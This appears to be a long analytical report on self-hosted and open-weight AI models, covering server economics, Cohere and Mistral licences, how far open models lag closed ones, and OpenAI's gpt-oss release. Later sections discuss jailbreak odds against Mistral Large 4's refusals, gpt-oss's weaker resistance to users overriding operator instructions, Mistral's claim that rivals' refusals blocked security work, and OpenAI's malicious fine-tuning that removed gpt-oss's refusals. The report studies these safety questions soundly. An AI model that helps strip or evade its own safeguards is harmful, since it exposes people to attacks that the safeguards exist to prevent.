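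Nolan reports that the episode made companies consider using more than one AI vendor. Using several vendors is cheaper than buying servers, and it would have worked in June, when other models were still available. Managed on-premises deployment might not have helped. If Akbank had already been running Fable 5 on AWS equipment, the order would presumably still have covered its Turkish staff, and AWS would have had to obey it. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines would have kept running, although a government could still ban companies from using one.

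Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, one of a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no special danger, but if the finding is right, the order withdrew a hosted model while anyone could keep running an open-weight model that could do the same thing.

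Customers can also lose a model for the more ordinary reason that its developer retires it. A developer may replace an old version because the new one is better or cheaper to run. That suits most customers, but it is less welcome to a bank that has spent months showing its regulator that the old version treats loan applicants fairly. With a copy of the weights, the bank could keep using the old version for as long as its machines worked. An open-weight model on a rented cloud server offers much of the same security, because the bank could move the weights to another host.

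### When a server pays for itself

Companies also turn to open-weight models to save money. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Nolan that companies were moving to them from the leading closed providers, partly to control costs. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, said in Gillin (2026), *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, that open-weight models were nearly as accurate as the most advanced models on business tasks, though he relied on a benchmark his own company had built. But customers can rent open-weight models from a cloud host, so a low price alone is not a reason to buy a server.

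Hosts usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, while a server costs almost the same whether it is busy or idle. Owning one therefore saves money only above a certain level of use, called the break-even utilisation:

u = C / (0.0036 × T × P)

Here C is the server's cost per hour in dollars, T is the number of tokens it processes per second at full load, and P is the API price in dollars per million tokens. The factor 0.0036 converts tokens per second into millions of tokens per hour. For example, a hypothetical server that costs $24 an hour and processes 10,000 tokens a second can process 36 million tokens in an hour at full load. At an API price of $2 per million tokens, the same work would cost $72, so the server breaks even at 24/72, or 33%, of full load.

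Office workers leave a server idle at night and at weekends. If they use it ten hours a day, five days a week, it runs for 50 of the week's 168 hours, or about 30%. That is less than the third needed to break even, so the server would lose money even if it ran at full load throughout those hours.

Staff make a larger difference. Suppose two engineers maintain the installation at a cost of $200,000 a year each, including overheads. Their combined $400,000, spread over every hour of the year, adds about $46 an hour. The organisation may also want spare machines in case one fails. In the table below, utilisation refers to the working servers, not the spares, and a figure above 100% means the installation can never pay for itself.

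| Installation | Cost per hour | Cost of the same output through an API | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, no staff | $24 | $72 | 33% |
| One server, two engineers | $70 | $72 | 97% |
| One server and one spare, two engineers | $94 | $72 | 130% |
| Ten servers and two spares, two engineers | $334 | $720 | 46% |
| The same, with an API price of $1 | $334 | $360 | 93% |
| The same, with an API price of $10 | $334 | $3,600 | 9% |

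On these assumptions, a small law firm with one server would lose money, while a large bank that kept ten busy could save some. The result depends most on the price used for comparison. A company that replaces a closed model at $10 with an open-weight one on its own machines breaks even at 9% and may attribute the saving to the machines. But if a cloud host sells the same open-weight model for $1, nearly all of the saving comes from changing models, and the company could have had it without buying hardware.

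Electricity is a small part of the $24. Akbank is building a cluster of 750 GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, in its own data centre with 1 megawatt of additional power, according to Ensonhaber's *Akbank'ın yeni nesil alt yapı yatırımı*. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a server with eight such chips would use about $1.07 of electricity an hour.

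Most of the rest pays for hardware, so its useful life matters a great deal. If the $24 is based on a four-year server life and the owner replaces the server after two, the cost doubles to $48 and the break-even point for a single server without staff rises from 33% to 67%. Halving the API price also doubles the break-even point. If both happen, it reaches 133%. Even then, an owner who has already paid for the server may reasonably keep using it because its running costs are low, so heavy use does not prove that buying it was a good decision.

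### Slow to build and soon out of date

In an opinion piece, *Running on-premise in an agentic world*, Gates (2026) calls on-premises AI costly, slow and quickly outdated. The claim that it is slow is plausible, at least for an organisation starting from nothing. Clubic notes that building the infrastructure for advanced AI takes years of investment, rare skills and chips in great demand. AWS offers to build this infrastructure for customers that supply the space and electricity.

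An installation built by AWS may still be expensive. Infobae reported that Amazon gave no prices when it announced on-site Claude. When AWS first presented AI Factories, an analyst quoted in ERP Today's *AWS Enters the AI Factory Race, Raising Stakes for Cloud-Data Sovereignty* warned that customers might have to commit to a high minimum spend over several years, as they do for a similar Oracle product. Customers with such a commitment would pay for idle capacity, as owners do.

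Hardware can also limit which models an organisation runs. Anyone can download a new open-weight model, but Gillin puts the largest at nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill about 3 terabytes of memory. A hospital that bought a server for a model a tenth of that size would have to buy more machines or stay with smaller models. Customers of AI Factories depend on AWS for both models and machines. DonanımHaber reports that they will get new Claude models as AWS introduces them in its cloud regions, though availability of the Fable models will vary by region.

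These objections apply most strongly to buyers who mainly want to save money. If a regulator rules out every hosted service, a bank has to weigh the cost of the server against having no model at all.

### What the usage figures measure

Open-weight models have quickly gained share on services that route requests to many models. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software, runs one such service. Gillin reports that the open-weight share of its tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, and Nolan put it at 29% in July. On OpenRouter, a similar service, eight of the ten most-used models in August were open-weight.

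These figures are almost useless for counting organisations that run models on their own machines, because a gateway sends requests to hosted models. A start-up that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company would be counted, but a ministry that runs the same model on its own servers would not, since it has no need of a gateway. The Vercel data therefore do not show whether on-premises use rose or fell during those eight months.

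Even as a measure of hosted use, the share is limited because it counts tokens rather than money. If a closed model's tokens cost ten times as much as an open-weight model's, 56% of the tokens would be only about 11% of the spending. Closed developers could then keep most of the revenue despite losing more than half of the traffic, although they would have lost whatever they used to earn on the work that moved.

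In *Amazon is building AI "factories" to run Trainium and GPU racks*, technology analyst Bob O'Donnell wrote that AI workloads on companies' own premises are common, citing a study of his own, and that interest extends well beyond regulated industries. He also described the shift to combining local data centres with the cloud as barely under way. Both statements can be true if many companies run AI on their own machines but each does only a small share of its AI work there. For example, if 60 out of 100 equally large companies each ran 2% of their AI work on their own machines, a survey could accurately report that 60% of companies use on-premises AI, although it would handle only 1.2% of the work. "AI" may also include older systems, such as those that detect card fraud, which a bank could have run in its own data centre long before it had a language model.

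Companies that sell surveys, servers or cloud services have an interest in the larger number. A more useful survey would ask organisations what share of their language-model tokens they process on their own premises, and whether better terms from a hosted service would persuade them to move that work. Sales figures would also help, including those from Cohere and Mistral, which sell models for customers to run themselves.

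The customers AWS names do not settle the matter. Infobae lists three organisations that want to use Claude through AI Factories: Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. Petrobras said it was still exploring the idea and weighing the economics. AWS also names Humain, a Saudi AI company, whose chief executive spoke of serving local and global demand for computing power, a different motive from keeping confidential data on site.

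Akbank is the most informative of these cases because it could run open-weight models on its own 750 GPUs without anyone's permission. Ensonhaber quotes Gökçay as saying that with its own cluster the bank wanted to design and manage technology rather than consume ready-made solutions. The bank's interest in Claude suggests that it does not consider open-weight models good enough for at least some of its work.

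## Cohere and Mistral: selling models that customers run themselves

The Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral develop AI models and sell them to organisations to run on their own machines. Their sales give some idea of how much organisations will pay for this, and therefore how much business a closed developer gives up by keeping its models off customers' machines.

Cohere opened a public API in 2022, according to Asplund's *Cohere at $150M ARR*, published by the research firm Sacra. In 2023, as larger rivals were winning over consumers with ChatGPT and programmers with Claude, Cohere shifted to banks, hospitals, governments and defence organisations that could not send sensitive data through somebody else's cloud.

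### What the customer buys

Cohere's customers sign multi-year contracts and pay licence fees to run its software on their own infrastructure. Asplund estimates that Cohere keeps 70–80% of its revenue after the direct costs of supplying the product, because customers also pay for the servers.

Cohere's main product is North, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Staff can use it to search and summarise company documents and to produce tables or slides (Çelebi, 2025, *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment*). North runs on a variant of Command, Cohere's family of language models, so the customer receives the weights as part of a larger package. Companies often deliver such software in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

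North can run in a company's own data centre, in a reserved part of a cloud company's network or on air-gapped machines. It can also connect to online services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, but an air-gapped installation cannot reach those and would have to work with documents already inside the organisation.

Cohere designed North to run on as few as two GPUs, which limits the size of the model. Two common data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 160 gigabytes in total. At one byte per parameter, the model must have fewer than 160 billion parameters, because the server also needs memory for the text it is processing. Two GPUs may be enough for a small department, but thousands of employees would need more.

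Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, needs far more hardware. It has about a trillion parameters, some of them divided among 128 sub-networks called experts. At each step it uses only four of these and one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, so about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next step may need different experts. Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and a compressed one needs four GB300s. The previous model, Large 3, fits on a single server of an older type; Mistral lists a compressed version for H100 or A100 chips, which many data centres already have.

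A company can download these models and run them with free software, so Mistral has to charge for something else. It trains custom models on a customer's knowledge, and it offers customers the training tools it uses itself through a product called Forge. It also sells hosted access. When Mistral released Large 4's weights, it charged $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for API access, about half the preview price three weeks earlier. The cut made self-hosting harder to justify on cost.

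### Free, non-commercial and restricted licences

Some of the weights these companies publish are free for any business to use, while others require a contract. Mistral released Large 3 and the smaller Ministral models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use, modification and resale. It released Small 4 under the same licence in March 2026 (Mistral, 2026). Medium 3.5 has a modified version of the MIT licence, another standard permissive licence, according to heise's *Mistral AI*.

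Mistral released a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, as it had promised. The licence is another modified MIT licence with one large exception. A company that sells "model as a service", directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Cornelißen explains that "model as a service" means giving outsiders access to the model through an API or hosted endpoint, with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data.

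For example, an insurer can run Large 4 to sort its own claims without asking Mistral. It can also sell other insurers a program that uses the model to summarise claims. If it lets those insurers send the model any prompt, it probably needs a licence, though Cornelißen notes that the boundary is unclear. The rule on affiliates could also apply to a supermarket chain that never sells AI but has a sister company that hosts models.

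| Weights | Use inside a business | Selling hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, Ministral 3 and Small 4 | Free | Free |
| Mistral Large 4 | Free, unless the company or an affiliate sells hosted models | Needs a licence from Mistral |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) and Cohere's Command A (2025) | Needs a commercial licence from the developer | Needs a commercial licence from the developer |
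| Mistral's specialised cybersecurity variant of Large 4 | Selected partners only | Not offered publicly |

The word "open" can be misleading for the models in the third row. Cohere published Command A's weights for non-commercial use, so a bank could download them for research but would still need a contract before using them in its business. Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* nevertheless describes Command as a family of open source models.

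Mistral loosened its license terms and then partly tightened them. Large 2 was free only for research and other non-commercial uses, Large 3 was free for everyone, and Large 4 is free for most companies but not for hosts, which sell access to the model. The new restriction protects Mistral's own hosting income and has little to do with safety. It is also fairly easy to enforce, because hosts have to advertise the models they offer, whereas Mistral would struggle to detect unlicensed use in a bank's internal software.

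### Safeguards after installation

North lets customers control which employees can see which data, limit how much an agent may do by itself, and keep audit trails. Like Google's on-premises tools, these features help a bank supervise its staff but leave the records with the bank. Cohere might learn of misuse through a support request or a contractual right to inspect the logs, but if the installation is air-gapped, it would depend on the bank to hand over the logs.

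Cohere still has some influence over a paying customer, since it can refuse to renew the contract or supply new versions. Mistral has less influence over a company that has downloaded Large 4 and needs no support. It could sue over a breach of the licence, but it would first have to find out about it.

Large 4 has refusals trained into its weights. In Mistral's tests, it refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks, the highest rate among the open models Mistral measured. The other 3.4% got through. If each new wording of a refused request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. If the attacker ran the model on their own server, Mistral would see none of the attempts, and the attacker could also train the refusals out.

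*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports Mistral's warning that the filters on its API do not automatically come with the weights, so teams running the model themselves must add their own. It also reports that Mistral uses data from live monitoring to adjust its safeguards. Most of that data presumably comes from hosted use, so Mistral would learn less about misuse as more customers ran the model themselves.

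During the preview of Large 4, Mistral let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with less moderation and greater cyber capabilities. It concluded that the model could make real attacks easier, adjusted the safeguards and published the weights on schedule. Mistral plans to improve the safeguards in the coming months, but Cornelißen points out that people who run the model themselves will have to install new versions to get the improvements.

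European law may require more of Mistral. The EU's AI Act eases some duties for freely licensed models, but not for those that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with a very large amount of computation. Mistral does not disclose in its documents how it classifies Large 4, according to news.at.

Mistral presents customers' control over safeguards as an advantage. In its announcement of the preview, Mistral argued that a provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, and that customers who run Large 4 themselves can work under their own policies. It cited a test in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero, which Mistral attributed to their refusing the task. The scores therefore reflect refusals as well as skill, and are weak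 evidence that Large 4 is the better model.

Companies may compete over what their models are allowed to do as well as where the models run. A security firm that can't get a hosted model to reproduce a vulnerability has a reason to leave, even if it doesn't mind sending its data to the cloud. A closed developer could respond by relaxing its filters for everyone, or by checking customers and relaxing them only for trusted security teams. Checking customers would keep access closed, and it resembles what Mistral did with its partners before releasing the weights.

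### Revenue and what it measures

These companies usually report annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their current subscriptions and contracts. If a bank signs a three-year contract for $9 million, a company may add $3 million to its ARR before receiving any money. Developers that charge by the token often multiply a recent month's revenue by twelve, which is misleading if that month was unusual.

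Cohere reported ARR of $240 million for 2025, according to Marchandon. Asplund had estimated $150 million in October 2025. Cohere (2026) announced that its ARR at the end of the third quarter of 2026 was 165% higher than a year earlier. Applying that growth to Asplund's estimate gives about $400 million, but this figure could be far off because it combines an outsider's estimate with the company's own growth rate.

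Asplund also estimates that private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue, which would be roughly $204 million of the $240 million. But these deployments can be in private clouds as well as in customers' own buildings. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) also groups the two together, stating that most customers run Mistral's models in "their own data centers and cloud environments". Neither company's figures show how much of its business depends on machines that the customer owns.

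Cohere said that its customer base had grown twentyfold in a year to 300, which implies about 15 customers a year earlier. If revenue rose to only 2.65 times its earlier level, average revenue per customer fell by about 87%. Many of the new customers may be running trials or small installations, or Cohere may have changed how it counts customers.

Both companies remain far smaller than the leading closed developers. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on a single source, and Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources. None of the figures below is audited, and the companies may calculate them differently.

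| Company | Annualised revenue | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | September 2026 | Axios, unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | Over $65 billion | End of July 2026 | Reuters, one unnamed source |
| Cohere | About $400 million | End of September 2026 | Asplund's 2025 estimate and Cohere's growth rate |
| Mistral | Roughly $400 million | Early 2026 | Reported run rate, older than the others |

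On these figures, Cohere and Mistral together earn about 0.6% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap has widened. Asplund put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $5 billion in July 2025, so it grew about thirteenfold in a year, while Cohere's nearly tripled. Staying out of customers' data centres may have lost Anthropic some business, but it did not prevent this growth.

This is evidence, though not conclusive, that a closed developer loses little business by refusing on-premises deployment. Some organisations that refuse hosted models use free open-weight ones and pay neither Cohere nor Mistral. Others may spend little because the models available to them are not good enough, and might pay much more for Claude. Cohere's customers also include the Canadian banks RBC and TD, which could spend large sums on hosted AI. A closed developer might want an on-premises product mainly to keep a competitor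 from gaining a foothold in such companies.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, once regarded as Germany's AI champion, shows that a wish for independence does not guarantee a good business. Its revenue in 2023 was less than €1 million, according to its latest public accounts. It later stopped trying to build the most advanced models and focused on helping governments and companies use AI.

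In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they planned to merge, and they signed a final agreement on 16 September. Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the merged company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) said they still needed regulatory approval and expected to complete the deal later in the year. By mid-November the deal was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

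The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is investing €500 million in the combined company and will supply computing capacity through its cloud business. The Canadian government has also joined Cohere's latest funding round, which aims to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars. Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion. These sums are many times the companies' yearly revenue, so both can keep competing for years even if sales disappoint. Some of the money comes from investors with political or strategic reasons to want an alternative to American suppliers.

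### Why a small supplier can matter in a tender

Governments and many large companies buy through tenders, in which suppliers bid to meet published requirements. The buyer typically excludes any bid that fails a mandatory requirement, then scores the rest on quality and price. If a ministry requires a model that runs air-gapped, a hosted model would be excluded before scoring, even if it would have scored 90 out of 100 for quality and Mistral's only 60.

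With both Cohere and Mistral available, a ministry can require that a model run on its own hardware and still have two bidders. Officials would hesitate to set that requirement if no supplier could meet it, and they would have little bargaining power if only one could. The two companies can therefore influence the terms of a tender even when their revenue is small. If the ministry sets the requirement, a closed developer has to offer an on-premises version, persuade the ministry to drop the requirement, or do without the contract.

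Mistral already has a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry. This shows that Mistral was acceptable to a demanding customer, but not how much the ministry will spend, because the agreement only sets the terms for later orders. Mistral can also make a case to such buyers based on continuity. Its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that companies could build cyber defences on open weights without fearing that the model would suddenly disappear.

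Buyers who choose this independence get a less capable model. Cornelißen reports that Large 4 scored 26 points on an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and several Chinese open-weight models were also ahead of Large 4. The difference may not matter to a ministry that wants to summarise files, but it probably will to a bank that wants agents to rewrite its old software. On a demanding programming test, Large 4 scored 19.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Such a bank has a reason to keep asking Anthropic for an on-premises version of Claude even though it can already run Mistral's models on its own hardware.

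Mistral is also expanding its hosted business. In August 2026 it announced that customers could choose whether its servers in Europe or the United States processed their requests, and it introduced a service with guaranteed availability. It plans to build up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Mistral said some customers wanted to supplement the infrastructure they manage themselves with capacity that Mistral operates. These customers seem willing to run at least part of their work on a trusted supplier's servers if those servers are in the right region.

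## Open-weight rivals and OpenAI's gpt-oss release

Mistral's customers accept a weaker model so that they can run it themselves. They would give up less capability with one of the best Chinese open-weight models. Those models still lag behind closed ones, but estimates of the lag vary with how researchers calculate it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The time since that date is that day's lag, and the four-month figure is the average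 of these daily lags.

"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples the benchmark results at random and recalculates the scores. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must simply have the higher score, the average lag grows to six months.

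Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter standard Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind on 28 May 2026, the last day of the period.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models.

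Cyber ability matters more for safety than average ability. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber ability of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

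AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with levels ranging from a technically minded beginner to someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The other kind was a simulated attack on a company's network, in which a model must plan and carry out a long sequence of steps by itself. The main example has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber tasks even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range suggests.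 AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

Other government tests appear less favourable to the open-weight models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

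These findings are compatible with a lag of a few months. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. An open-weight model that in June matched the best closed model of February would be only four months behind, but could still be much less capable than the best model of June. The same thing happens with general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, then the leader, scored 60.

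Newer estimates of the lag are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the group's work on the subject, gives about seven months in September 2026 for a test of answering questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October it gives six to seven months for cyber ability, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
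| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 only | Just under 7 months |
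| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag fell between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, and the methods differ too much for direct comparison. But no estimate in the table exceeds seven months. A bank that takes a year to approve new software would hardly notice such a delay in a model that summarises contracts. The delay might matter a great deal to a security team, because attackers may already be using something better. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that finds them.

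### Prices at similar ability

AISI also compared the models' costs at their developers' advertised prices. A simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The next table covers only the separate tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model of similar ability | Cost per task | Saving |
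|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 98% |

A customer would not save this much on all its work. Tasks that both models always solve are probably the easier ones, and on harder tasks a cheap model's failures may cost more in staff time than the model saves in tokens. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the actual computing cost may differ from the advertised price. Still, a closed developer that charges 45 times as much for the same result has to offer something else, such as higher ability on difficult work. Very low hosted prices also make it harder for a customer to recoup the cost of its own server, so price competition among hosts might draw customers to open-weight models while keeping them in the cloud.

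### From DeepSeek R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI judged that R1 rivalled OpenAI's closed o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Until then, companies that wanted a reasoning model mostly had to use one running on someone else's servers.

R1 may not have taken much business from closed developers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas they consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if the claim is roughly right, few customers had left OpenAI for R1, and it affected the company mainly as a warning about later models.

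The same month, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a public Q&A on Reddit whether the company would release model weights. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," he replied, adding that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. People often repeat that phrase without the rest of the answer, which Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced in full. Altman also said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not the company's highest priority at the time.

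Altman said in March that open models were on the way, and on 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI described the release as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted, but she considered it clearly a strategic response to open-source competition.

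OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) justifies the release by citing the needs of smaller organisations and poorer countries that may lack the budget or flexibility for closed models, and of researchers who want to study how models reason. It also argues that capable open-weight models made in the United States help spread AI on democratic terms. Altman likewise told reporters that he was excited for the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. Neither statement mentions China, but both would make little sense unless the main alternatives were Chinese.

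OpenAI also wanted to reach organisations that run models themselves. Before the release, it worked with AI Sweden (the Swedish national centre for applied AI), the French telephone company Orange, and Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses business data. The work ranged from hosting the models on-premises for data security to fine-tuning them on specialised data. OpenAI did not say which partner did what, or whether any later used the models in daily work. The trials show that OpenAI saw enough demand for on-premises models to mention it on the day of release.

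The order of events fits the argument that competition erodes closed access. OpenAI had defended closed access on safety grounds for years, but it published weights within seven months of a strong open-weight model appearing. Altman's qualifications fit less well, because publishing a rival to R1 would presumably have been a high priority if R1 had urgently threatened sales. OpenAI also had reasons other than lost customers to want an open model. The gpt-oss models work with the same programming interface as its hosted ones, so a developer who starts with free weights can later move to a paid model with little effort.

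### What OpenAI released and what it kept

Both models divide most of their parameters among experts and use only four experts per layer for each token, much as Mistral Large 4 does. This makes them fast for their size.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
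| Size of the file of weights | 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) | 12.8 GiB (about 14 gigabytes) |
| Memory needed | One 80-gigabyte GPU | 16 gigabytes |

The files are small because OpenAI compressed them. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, which would bring gpt-oss-120b to about 234 gigabytes and require at least three GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. OpenAI stored the experts' parameters, which make up over 90% of the total, in a format called MXFP4 that uses 4.25 bits each. It also did the later part of the training with this compression in place, so the models adapted to it. A hospital can therefore run gpt-oss-120b on a single data-centre GPU, and gpt-oss-20b fits on a good laptop.

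OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, the same as for Mistral Large 3, and added a short usage policy. Unlike Mistral with Large 4, OpenAI did not restrict who could host the models. It prepared the launch with many hosting providers, including Microsoft's Azure and AWS, but did not offer the models through its own API.

OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests. The open model did better in competition mathematics and much better on health questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports tests on which gpt-oss-120b was weaker.

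| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in 14 languages, correct answers | 81.3% | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| Short factual questions, correct answers | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| Short factual questions, wrong answers | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| Questions about people, wrong answers | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| Resisting users who try to override the operator's instructions | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
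| Resisting known tricks for getting violent content | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |

Some of these weaknesses matter more on-premises. The models answered the factual questions without web access, as they would on an air-gapped machine, so a ministry would need to supply its own documents rather than rely on the models' memory. The results on overriding instructions matter to anyone who offers gpt-oss to staff or the public. An insurer may instruct the model never to reveal another customer's claim, but a persistent user is more likely to get round that instruction with gpt-oss than with o4-mini. OpenAI suggests that developers fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter, which is an advantage of having the weights but requires people who know how to do it.

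At the launch, OpenAI declined to publish benchmark comparisons with DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, another Chinese open-weight family. Epoch AI later gave gpt-oss-120b an ECI score of 140.8, close to o3-mini (141.6) and the May 2025 version of R1 (142.2). Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 145.8, and o4-mini scored 146.9. The uncertainty is large, about six points either way for gpt-oss-120b, but the scores suggest that OpenAI had not caught up with the best Chinese open-weight model. However, gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than Qwen3-235B, which has twice as many total parameters and more than four times as many active ones.

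OpenAI did not release the training data or anything that made its best models better. According to Goldman, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that OpenAI had used only publicly known components in the design. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told her that companies release weights this way to be useful to the public without risking their core business. The models handle only text, and OpenAI recommended its API to customers who wanted images or built-in tools.

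GPT-5 came out two days later, without downloadable weights, and scored 150.0 on the ECI, about nine points above the model OpenAI had just given away. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's later flagship models, up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, as available only through an API. In 2026, public tests of leading open-weight models mostly cover GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi. Chinese competition may have forced OpenAI to publish weights in 2025, but it did not make the company keep matching the best open-weight models or publish its own best model.

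### Training the model to do harm

OpenAI had only one chance to decide whether gpt-oss was safe enough to release. Other developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that such tests cover only the model as released, but an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could by retraining it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

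OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests by rewarding compliance. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability, so the safety training would not stop a competent attacker.

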